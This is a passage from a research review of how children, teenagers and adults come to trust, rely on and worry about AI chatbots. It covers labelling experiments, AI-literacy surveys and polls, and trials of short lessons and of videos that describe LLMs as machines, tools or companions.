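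Some of the teenagers also checked answers on Google, and some asked ChatGPT for its sources, which made them trust it more. ChatGPT may invent sources, so asking for them is only useful if the pupil then opens them. The participants came from summer programmes in subjects such as healthcare careers and computer science, so they may have been better informed than most people their age.

A short label on AI-generated content can raise or lower trust. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, randomly assigned 60 pupils aged 15 to 18 at a school in Henan, China, to see AI-generated social media content with no label, a simple label or a more detailed one. A simple label on a bot's comments increased pupils' trust in the bot and their willingness to interact with it. A simple label on news posts with AI-generated pictures reduced trust, and a longer label that advised caution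 made pupils less willing to share the posts. General trust in AI hardly changed.

Random assignment makes this better evidence about causes than the interviews. Still, the researchers compared many outcomes using only 54 valid questionnaires, so some of the differences could be due to chance. If the main pattern holds, pupils treat "this is AI" as reassuring in a conversation and as a warning in the news. A lesson that taught them only to look for AI labels would not teach them what to do after finding one.

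### Differences by age

Younger children in Ozturk and colleagues' study preferred more confident chatbots. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average confidence setting was 2.68 at ages 7 to 9, 2.62 at ages 10 to 13 and 2.29 at ages 14 to 18. The oldest group set transparency highest. Younger children also talked more about whether a chatbot was kind or well behaved. In one primary class, a pupil reportedly distrusted a chatbot modelled on a character from a class story because the character had eaten everybody's picnic.

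Age may not explain these differences. The youngest children attended a three-week summer school, the middle group a two-day camp and the oldest a weekly online course, and each group did somewhat different activities. The researchers also relied on teachers' notes to learn what the youngest children thought. They treat the comparison as exploratory.

Jayathilake and Ma's review also links types of response to stages of child development. It reports that romantic attachment to chatbots and deliberate abuse of them appear only from about age 12, but both findings come from a single study, so they show little about when such behaviour begins. The review also concludes that dual consciousness, or seeing a chatbot as made by humans and yet able to act by itself, is largely absent before about age 7, but its own table lists children of that age who hold this view. Few of the reviewed studies involved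 children under six.

Children may see chatbots as less human as they get older without trusting them less. Ozturk and colleagues cite research by Hoehl and others in which older children were less inclined to see machines as human but more inclined to trust information from them. The Shanghai interviews suggest something similar, which is a reason to measure trust separately from how human children think chatbots are.

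To measure the effect of age, researchers would need to give younger and older pupils the same chatbot and task in the same kind of setting. They would also need a comparison group that hadn't taken the lesson to measure its effect. Ozturk and colleagues' middle- and high-school pupils reported greater awareness of hallucination after the workshop, but without such a group, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the lessons rather than from using chatbots or answering the same questions twice.

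The tasks would also have to include correct AI answers. In Liu and colleagues' game, the AI's suggestion was always flawed, so a child who distrusted the AI in general would have looked as discerning as one who had spotted the mistake.

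## Surveys of AI knowledge, trust, confidence and worry

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report seven studies in which people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were usually more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it or to have it carry out a task. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers put to four groups of people the idea that those who know more about AI are more eager to use it, between 64% and 74% of each group agreed.

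In one of these studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and read a one-page report written by ChatGPT. They then rated how they would use such a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer on the test was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or half a point for ten answers. About two in five students failed an attention check, but the result held when they were excluded.

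### Why knowing less might make AI more appealing

Tully and colleagues think AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. If a program can predict which jokes people will find funny, someone who knows little about AI may suppose it has a sense of humour and feel awe, while someone who knows about pattern-matching will be less impressed. In a sample of 1,006 US adults, people with lower AI literacy scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this agreement statistically accounted for part of their greater receptivity to AI.

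That analysis can't show which came first, because people who already liked AI may have been more willing to call it magical. Tully and colleagues got better evidence by varying the tasks. Some participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while others considered related tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. Lower scorers were more open than higher scorers to AI for tasks like the editorial, but less open to it for tasks like checking sources.

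People who scored lower on AI literacy were keener to use AI, despite thinking less of it and fearing it more. In a study of 1,000 people, they rated AI as less capable and were more afraid that it would harm humanity, including by turning against people or making them obsolete. Teachers therefore can't assume that a pupil who is frightened of AI will use it cautiously.

Receptivity to AI is also different from the ability to tell when AI is reliable, which none of the seven studies measured. People who scored higher on AI literacy and avoided AI might therefore have judged its reliability well or merely been reluctant to use it.

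### Does the finding hold for chatbots?

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed data from one of Tully and colleagues' studies, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. The overall link between higher AI literacy and less use held up, but mainly because of image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. The predicted chance of never having used such a tool rose from 50% for people with very low AI literacy (two standard deviations below average) to 82% for those with very high literacy (two above). For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

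The link for writing assistants became statistically significant when Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same factors as Tully and colleagues, so it can't be ruled out. The undergraduates' answers also concerned a chatbot, but they described what students would do rather than what they had done. The evidence that less knowledge goes with more use is therefore fairly weak for the kind of AI that pupils use most.

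The reanalysis included no new participants, but some independent support comes from a study of 800 adults in Israel, described in *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure AI literacy. People who knew more about how to interpret AI-generated information, or about AI's role in society, tended to trust generative AI less. However, the study measured trust rather than use.

### Overconfidence among ChatGPT users

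*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by Aalto University in Finland, seemed to find that AI literacy had a very different effect. In its first study, 246 US adults answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT, which they had to message at least once per question. They averaged about 13 correct answers, three more than people who had worked without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had got about 17. A second study, which paid 452 people for accurate self-assessment, found the same pattern.

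Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, summed this up as "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the SNAIL questionnaire asked people how well they understood and used AI, and did not test them. Someone who generally thinks highly of their own abilities would probably rate both their AI skills and their performance on the logic questions highly.

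The order of the tasks may also have contributed, because participants filled in SNAIL after the logic questions. Those who believed they had done well with ChatGPT may have rated their AI skills more generously. The study therefore gives little reason to think that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident.

People who use AI don't always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average they slightly underestimated them, with no significant difference between those who had worked with AI and those who had not. This may differ from the ChatGPT result because predicting a score on a short test is a different task from judging 20 answers already given with ChatGPT's help.

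### Tested and self-rated AI literacy

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan both a self-rating questionnaire and a test. In the questionnaire, teachers rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". One test question described four tasks related to a video game and asked which called for a high temperature setting. The answer was brainstorming new character designs, where varied output is useful.

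The self-ratings matched the test scores poorly. Correlations between parts of the self-rating and the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some mismatch is to be expected, since a teacher could use AI every day and never have heard of temperature. When Verí combined three studies of German-speaking adults, the correlation was 0.055, and the margin of error included zero. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so other questionnaires might do better.

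Tully and colleagues linked AI literacy to less enthusiasm and Fernandes and colleagues linked it to more confidence, partly because they measured literacy differently. Tully and colleagues counted correct answers, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate themselves. The first study also looked at whether people wanted to use AI, and the second at whether they overestimated their scores when using it, so both findings could be true of the same people.

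Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire about how people check and reflect on AI output. People who scored higher on it were also better at judging whether claims were true in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based system. Self-reports may therefore be more useful when they ask pupils what they do than when they ask how good they are, although self-reports failed to predict behaviour in a French school workshop.

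Researchers sometimes subtract a test score from a self-rating and call the difference overconfidence. Suppose two equally able pupils both expect to score 13 out of 20, but by luck one gets 15 and the other gets 11. The first would look underconfident and the second overconfident. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which includes an analysis of Canadian adults' skills and confidence, avoids difference scores for this reason.

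### What teenagers do with AI and what worries them

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed a representative sample of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% used chatbots and 54% had used them for help with schoolwork. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

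The poll covered most of the risks that AI lessons discuss, but in different ways:

| Subject | Who the percentage describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | All teens: pupils at their school use AI to cheat at least somewhat often | 59% |
| Companionship | All teens: have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Overreliance, lost thinking or creativity | Teens who expect AI to harm society: gave this as a reason | 34% |
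| Jobs | The same group | 25% |
| Misinformation | The same group | About 10% |
| AI as a threat, or open to misuse | The same group | About 10% |

The last four rows describe only the quarter of teenagers who expected AI's effect on society to be negative. So fewer than one in ten of all teenagers both expected harm and mentioned overreliance, and about 3% both expected harm and mentioned misinformation. These figures understate how common the worries are, because teenagers answered in their own words and many would probably have agreed with a worry if the poll had named it. But they suggest that when teenagers think about harm to society, the first thing that comes to mind is not the invented facts that many AI lessons focus on.

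Concern about loss of control is harder to count because McClain and colleagues' category doesn't separate it from concern about misuse. One girl told Pew that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans", which combines the two.

Teenagers' confidence in AI also depended on the task in the survey. About half thought today's AI would do worse than people at hiring, and 15% thought it would do better. For teaching someone a skill, about a third thought AI would do better and a quarter thought it would do worse. Around a quarter were unsure about AI's abilities in hiring or medical diagnosis, which seems reasonable for people with no experience of either.

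British polls also found widespread use. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports that 60% of the 2,087 teenagers Survation interviewed for the BBC used generative AI. Just over half had used it for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023. Only 28% were worried about AI, and 66% were not. Use was higher in a Google survey of 6,000 UK teenagers, two-thirds of whom used AI at least a couple of times a week. *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 77% said they always or often considered whether what they found online could be trusted. This shows little about how often teenagers check a chatbot's answers, because the question covered everything online and it is easier to say one stops to think than to do it.

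### Harm to oneself and harm to society

In McClain and colleagues' survey, more teenagers expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years (26%) than on themselves (15%). Some of the difference may reflect uncertainty, since 17% were unsure how AI would affect them personally and 8% were unsure how it would affect society.

These answers may be consistent. A pupil may benefit from a chatbot's help with maths and also believe that widespread cheating makes school grades less meaningful. But a pupil who thinks only other people become too dependent on AI could give the same answers. To tell these pupils apart, researchers would have to ask each pupil about the same risk twice, once for themselves and once for others, and compare the answers with how the pupil actually uses AI.

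Young adults' views on jobs show a similar gap. Their concern about AI is rising, according to a Pew survey that Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. In June 2026, 73% of Americans aged 18 to 29 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024, according to 财联社's *美国年轻人对AI态度大转弯* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey. In a separate poll of Americans aged 18 to 34, described by Talev (2026) in *Youth poll*, 3% said they had lost a job to AI and 24% knew someone affected. Most people who expect fewer jobs are therefore probably not going by their own experience, though they could still be right, since their forecast is about the next 20 years.

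### Are AI lessons linked to more worry or to better-directed worry?

Worry is better directed when it matches the size of each risk. A pupil might come to worry more about some risks and less about others, yet report the same overall level of worry. Most surveys can't detect this change because their questions are about AI in general. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) uses a more promising method, with questions about concern over twelve named risks and then about the risk in ten specific uses of AI. Adding data on how reliable the AI is in each use would show whether people's worries match the risks.

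The evidence on knowledge and worry is mixed. People who scored higher on Tully and colleagues' test were less afraid of AI's effects on humanity, while adults in Israel who knew more about AI trusted generative AI less. These findings could mean that knowledge reduces general fear and increases doubt about particular answers, but the studies used different people and different tests. Less fear is also an improvement only if the fear was exaggerated. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites research linking computer and AI literacy to greater concern about personal data.

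Trust in AI and general attitudes towards it can also move in opposite directions. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) measured participants' attitudes on five-point scales before and after a workshop in which they helped to design AI for mental health support. Average trust in chatbots' information and advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92, while general attitudes towards AI became more positive, from 3.23 to 3.59. Measuring only one of these would have given a misleading picture of how the young adults' views changed. The before-and-after comparison doesn't prove that the workshop caused either change.

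Comparing people who have taken AI lessons with people who haven't is no more conclusive if they chose for themselves whether to take them. In a hypothetical school of 200 pupils, half are very interested in technology. Of the interested pupils, 60% already worry that chatbots invent facts, compared with 20% of the others. An optional AI course is taken by 80 of the interested pupils and 20 of the others, and it has no effect on anyone's worries.

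| | Took the course | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Interested pupils who worry | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Other pupils who worry | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All pupils who worry | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

A survey at the end of the year would find that pupils who took the course were nearly twice as likely to worry about invented facts. The whole gap comes from who signed up, though the school might credit the course. Comparing interested pupils only with other interested pupils removes the gap, as the first two rows show. In practice, researchers can make such comparisons only for differences between pupils that they have thought to measure.

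The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' study of teachers. They found a group of teachers with no previous AI training who scored low on both the self-rating and the test. Training may have helped the others, or teachers who already knew and cared about AI may have been more likely to seek it out.

The imaginary school could test its course's effect by offering places by lottery. About 40% of pupils would then be worried at the start, both among those offered a place and among those not. A clear gap between the two groups at the end would be good evidence that the course had changed how many pupils were worried.

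## Experiments that change how AI is described

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with their videos about LLMs. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch the machine, tool or companion video, or no video, and asked what they thought LLMs were like. In August 2025, they repeated the experiment with 604 other adults, who also answered factual questions with help from an AI.

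### Machine, tool or companion

Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator and a similar passage on how LLMs learn from data. The machine video explained next-word prediction, using the unfinished sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". The tool video listed uses for LLMs and gave advice, such as making requests specific and rewording them if the output is unsatisfactory. The companion video compared talking to an LLM to talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you", and showed the LLM as a robot, while the other two showed it as a box.

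Participants then rated how fully LLMs possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The table gives the main results of both experiments.

| Measure | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 mental capacities (1 to 7) | Companion video / everyone else | 2.76 / 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities only | Companion video / everyone else | 5.00 / 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities only | Companion video / everyone else | 2.15 / 1.62 |
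| Trust in LLM outputs (1 to 7) | Tool video / companion video | 4.77 / 4.31 |
| Confidence in getting LLMs to do what one wants (1 to 7) | Tool video / no video | 5.39 / 4.70 |
| AI answers accepted | Companion video / tool video | 76.6% / 74.4% (no reliable difference) |
| Self-contradictory AI answers accepted | Machine video / all participants | 57% / 62% |

The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. The effect was modest, though, with differences of about 0.4 standard deviations in both overall capacity ratings and trust, judging from the paper's confidence intervals. Even after the companion video, ratings of emotional capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale.

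The machine and tool videos didn't lower these ratings compared with no video. Explaining next-word prediction therefore did little to change adults' beliefs about whether LLMs have minds, perhaps because people who saw no video already gave low ratings (2.44 on average).

People who watched a video were also more confident in their ratings than people who had not (4.95 against 4.47). The videos gave conflicting accounts of LLMs, so a pupil's greater confidence after a lesson doesn't show that the pupil understands LLMs better.

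The tool video produced the highest trust, but it also included advice on using LLMs. Its viewers may have trusted LLMs more because they had learned how to get better results, rather than because the narrator called an LLM a tool.

### What a contradiction did to acceptance

In the second experiment, each participant answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether one can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a response of about 100 words from "Theta", a fictitious AI system whose text the researchers had generated with GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were correct, and half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. One response said that diving at Port Royal was possible, then said that the Jamaican government had banned it completely, and ended by recommending the licensed tours.

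Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched (p = 0.487). Contradictions mattered much more. People accepted 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the self-contradictory ones, compared with 87% and 57% after the machine video. A contradiction cut the odds of acceptance by about 65% among people who had seen no video and by about 81% among those who had seen the machine video, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004).

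The machine video may have worked because it gave viewers a reason to expect such lapses. They had heard that an LLM chooses each word by probability, so a text that lost coherence would not surprise them. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Noticing the contradictions didn't help people choose the right answer, because Theta was right equally often with and without them. Participants were about 45% accurate in both cases, so the experiment can't show that the machine video made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Noticing contradictions is still useful outside the laboratory, since two contradictory statements can't both be true.

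The video offered no visible protection against a false answer that is internally consistent, as a blurb for *Tidewater Dreams* can be.

### Why belief, trust and reliance came apart

The companion video made people believe more strongly that LLMs have minds, the tool video produced the most trust, and neither had a detectable effect on how often people accepted answers. One reason the trust and reliance results differ is that Chen and colleagues asked about trust in LLM outputs in general but measured reliance on particular answers from Theta. The trust ratings also came from the first experiment and the reliance results from the second, so they don't show whether the people who trusted LLMs most also relied on Theta most.

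In the second experiment, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to LLMs accepted slightly more of Theta's answers. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of acceptance. Belief in emotional capacities did not predict acceptance. The companion video had raised ratings of cognitive capacities by about half a point. Even if such beliefs directly cause reliance, which a correlation can't show, half a point would raise acceptance by less than two percentage points. The experiment found a gap of about that size between companion viewers and everyone else, but it is far too small to distinguish from chance with 604 people. Any effect of the videos on reliance in this task must therefore have been small.

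Flaws in Theta's written reasoning affected people more than the video they had seen earlier, because they had the reasoning in front of them and were unlikely to know the answers themselves. Working with Theta also weakened the video's effect on belief. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities after answering the questions gave an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first.

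People can believe an AI has a mind without trusting what it says, just as they may think a friend is kind and still not believe the friend's account of the offside rule. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that people's trust in an LLM depended more on how coherent it seemed than on its warmth, and that friendliness without competence frustrated them. In *CompanionSim* (2026), women in a US sample trusted chatbots less when the chatbots behaved like companions, while men and the younger half of the sample showed no significant effect.

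Changing only the vocabulary may affect trust even less than a five-minute video does. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, written either in human-like terms or without them. Overall, the human-like descriptions did not make people more likely to trust the products, and the type of product seemed to matter more. Teachers may have other good reasons to replace "the AI thinks", such as drawing attention to the developers, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that the change will make pupils less trusting.

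### Caring, manipulative or without motives

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2023) reports a larger effect from a much shorter message. In the study, 160 people talked to the same chatbot, which gave mental health advice and ran on GPT-3, an early LLM. Beforehand, some read that the chatbot had caring motives, some that it had manipulative motives, and some that it had no motives.

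People who expected a caring chatbot rated its trustworthiness at 5.13 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.59 for those who expected a chatbot with no motives and 3.81 for those who expected a manipulative one. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings is about 0.8 standard deviations. People who expected a caring chatbot also found it more empathetic and its advice more effective.

In a parallel experiment, 150 people talked to ELIZA, a simple program that follows rules written in advance. The same descriptions made no difference to trust, which was about 2 in every group. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that ELIZA often said things that made no sense. A description seems able to influence how people view a system that works tolerably well, but not to make them trust one that obviously doesn't.

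The effect of the caring message seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' result, since their companion video also described a caring AI but left trust lower than the tool video did. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues' participants were getting mental health advice, and caring is arguably part of giving it well. Caring matters less when someone wants to know whether food takes seven or thirty seconds to reach the stomach, one of Theta's questions.

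The manipulative message framed the chatbot as an agent with a motive, as the caring message did, but trust fell instead of rising. The groups' ratings of how human the chatbot seemed did not differ significantly. Asking pupils what a system is trying to achieve therefore does not automatically encourage them to trust it, because the effect depends partly on what they conclude about its aims.

Describing an AI as "caring" or "manipulative" only partly tests the agent framing, because those words describe human character, and an agent in a lesson might simply pursue a goal that its user has set. Chen and colleagues' videos don't test that description either, although the real-world statements that inspired their companion video include a defense of saying "the model aims to accomplish Y".

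Nor did Pataranutaporn and colleagues' ratings show whether anybody followed the chatbot's advice.

### A chart of an AI's values

A description of AI seemed to change behaviour in a writing experiment by Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. The 149 participants, from India and the United States, wrote short texts about subjects such as a favourite food or holiday. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested the next few words, which they could accept by pressing a key.

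Gao and colleagues put 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, to GPT-4o. They made a bar chart of the AI's "values" from its answers, including how important it rated family, work and religion, and showed it to some participants before they wrote essays. AI suggestions made up 24% of the text these participants wrote, compared with 36% in the group that saw no chart (an effect of 0.40 standard deviations). Their essays were also less alike and more often included something personal, such as the story behind a family cornbread recipe.

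However, the two groups also answered the 15 questions about their own values at different times, those without the chart before writing and those with it afterwards. Two further groups are the fairer comparison because they answered the questions first and then saw the chart, either by itself or beside their own answers. They used roughly 13% less AI text than the group without the chart, a difference that could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that comparing one's own values with the AI's made it seem more like a person and so encouraged trust. The questions themselves may also have affected how people wrote. The main statistical test also seems to have counted each person's two texts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

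If the effect is real, writers may have responded to a message more than Theta's users did because they could easily do their task without help. Anyone can describe a favourite food, but few people know how many moving parts an eye has.

Using less AI text also does not mean catching more errors. A sentence about one's favourite holiday can be bland or untrue to the writer, but it rarely contains a mistake that someone could look up. Most of the suggestions in the experiment were neutral towards the values in the chart, so people who used fewer of them were not singling out biased phrases to reject. Encouraging pupils to use their own words is helpful for a personal essay, but during a chemistry question it might lead them to reject a correct answer.

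### Messages about AI risk

Some critics argue that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts people from harm it already does, such as reproducing bias. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 adults in the United States and Britain. Each group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across groups.

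Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, readers also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave weak evidence that the headlines distract people from immediate harms. Readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was of borderline statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this result.

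In the third experiment, all groups, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones.

This is good evidence that adults can worry about both existential risks and immediate harms. But distraction can also affect what people think of unprompted, which rating scales don't capture well. In the third experiment, participants rated every statement about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits, so the questionnaire reminded them of bias and misinformation. A person might rate bias as a serious problem when asked but never raise it in a conversation about AI.

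Freire and colleagues add that the result does not show what happens to institutions' funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers some of this evidence and finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk.

In a school that has only three hours to teach AI, time spent on loss of control over AI reduces the time left for biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that teaching pupils about loss of control is unlikely to make them dismiss hiring bias, but it doesn't show how teachers should divide the time.

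In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used message tests with 1,063 people to support their case that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. They are campaigners who want people to act, so it makes sense for them to look for the message that raises concern most. A teacher has to ask whether the concern is justified, and neither this study nor Hoes and Gilardi's compared people's worries with the actual size of the risks.

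### Experiments with children

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned under-18s to different descriptions of a chatbot or LLM. The experiment with pupils in Henan varied whether AI-generated content was labelled as such, but not what pupils heard about the nature of AI. The closest evidence comes from children playing with robots.

van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, randomly assigned 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 to one of two versions of a 12-minute session with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao said exactly the same things in both. It chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, the interruptions explained that the robot lacked human capacities such as emotions and self-awareness. After the story,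 for example, the experimenter said that someone had put it into Nao's computer beforehand. The other children heard unrelated remarks, such as that fairy tales often feature dragons and witches.

Children who heard about the robot's limits saw it as less alive and less human-like and trusted it less, but felt just as close to it. The experiment measured trust as the belief that the robot was honest and well-meaning, so it can't show whether the children became better at spotting wrong answers.

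An earlier experiment found a much smaller effect. Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, introduced a fluffy robot to 22 children aged 3 to 7, either as a "new friend" or as a machine that an adult called "it". The introduction did not change what the children said about the robot. About three-quarters of them said it could think, and all those who answered said it could be happy. Children who had met it as a machine looked at it more during one task and less during part of another. With so few children and so many comparisons, these differences could easily be due to chance.

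van Straten and colleagues suggest why their own interruptions worked better. Children can believe that people built a robot and also that it has a mind, so telling them it is a machine contradicts nothing they believe. Telling them that it has no feelings does. This fits the dual consciousness that Jayathilake and Ma found in children who use chatbots. It may also help explain why Chen and colleagues' machine video left adults' beliefs about minds where they were, since it explained the mechanism without denying any mental capacity. A lesson on next-word prediction may therefore need to say separately what follows for feelings and intentions.

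Results vary when the robot itself provides the information. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 felt less close to a robot, and trusted it less, if it told them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. But in van Straten, Peter and Kühne's experiment with 168 children aged 7 to 10, a robot's description of itself changed neither trust nor closeness.

The adult results may not hold in a classroom. A research digest from the British Psychological Society reports that young children's trust in what a robot tells them depends on how much of a mind they think it has. If they treat chatbots the same way, describing a chatbot as a companion could raise their trust even though it did not raise adults'.

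Teenagers may also respond differently to friendliness. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents rated a warm, relational chatbot as more trustworthy than a more transparent one (3.95 against 3.64) and felt much closer to it (3.62 against 2.83), but found both equally helpful. The study changed how the chatbot spoke, not how anyone described it. The difference in trust was less secure than the difference in closeness, which held up when the researchers adjusted for how often the adolescents used ChatGPT and several other factors.

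Chen and colleagues' participants also differed from pupils in education and experience with LLMs. In the second experiment, 95% had at least a four-year degree, and the researchers excluded anyone who used LLMs more than twice a week. Many teenagers use chatbots more often than that. A 15-year-old who uses one for homework every day may pay little attention to a five-minute description of it, and an 8-year-old who has never used one may simply believe the teacher.

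## Short AI lessons tested on adults

Morrill and Noetel (2023) reported that university students who read a five-minute text about AI became less likely to follow wrong AI advice and also less likely to reject correct advice. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes this result in a summary of earlier trials.

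Researchers were testing short AI lessons on adults before ChatGPT was released. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied lessons for people with no training in machine learning. In an experiment Chiang and Yin published in 2021, participants read a short text warning that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. According to Puppart and Aru, the warning significantly reduced overreliance.

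The warning matters because a model learns patterns from its training examples, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. A model trained on house sales in one city might estimate prices there well but be badly wrong about a farm. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) explains that a model's measured accuracy on one dataset is therefore an unreliable guide to how far people should rely on it. Chiang and Yin's text gave readers a reason to be more careful with some cases than others. The advice is harder to apply to a chatbot, because users rarely know what its training text contained. Puppart and Aru caution that people may trust chatbots differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments.

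### Which health questions to ask ChatGPT

Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested a lesson on which health questions are risky to ask ChatGPT. They recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had no university education. They randomly assigned each person to see an animation lasting 3 minutes 40 seconds, seven images with the same content, or an official poster about healthy eating. The analysis covered 592 people.

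Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, the web page that hosts the animation and images, explains that ChatGPT can help with definitions or a general description of a condition, but may not be able to tell which treatment suits a person because it doesn't have their full medical history. The page adds that a confident tone is no reason to trust an answer.

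After the lesson, participants rated seven questions from 1 (definitely avoid asking ChatGPT) to 5 (definitely try). Four were lower-risk questions about general knowledge, such as "What is gout?" The other three asked for personal advice, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for gout.

| Average score | Animation | Images | Healthy-eating poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
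| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The animation taught people to treat lower-risk and higher-risk questions differently, which calibrated trust requires. People who saw the poster preferred lower-risk questions by 0.77 points, while those who saw the animation preferred them by 1.52 points, almost twice as much. The fall in trust scores alone could not show this, because it would also fit a lesson that had simply put people off ChatGPT. But the animation did not make people less willing to ask what gout is, as such a lesson should have.

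Participants in the trial saw no answers from ChatGPT, so the result is little evidence of whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who now asks ChatGPT only general questions may still believe a false reply. Participants were also tested soon after learning to avoid asking for treatment advice, and some may have repeated what they had heard without meaning to act on it. Ayre and colleagues warn that people may not act on their intentions.

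The animation may have worked better than the pictures because people spent longer on it. The software kept them on the animation's page for its full length but let them leave the images after a minute, so the trial does not show that animation is a better format.

### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, instead taught people how developers train a model. Their game, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and puts the player in the model's place. The player first predicts the next token in a text, then answers questions by imitating examples, and finally chooses which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. A wrong choice raises the player's "loss", the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

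The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Players then rated their own AI literacy at 55.22 out of 70, compared with 51.44 for those who watched the video, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Self-ratings often match test scores poorly, so this is better evidence of how much players felt they knew than of how much they actually knew.

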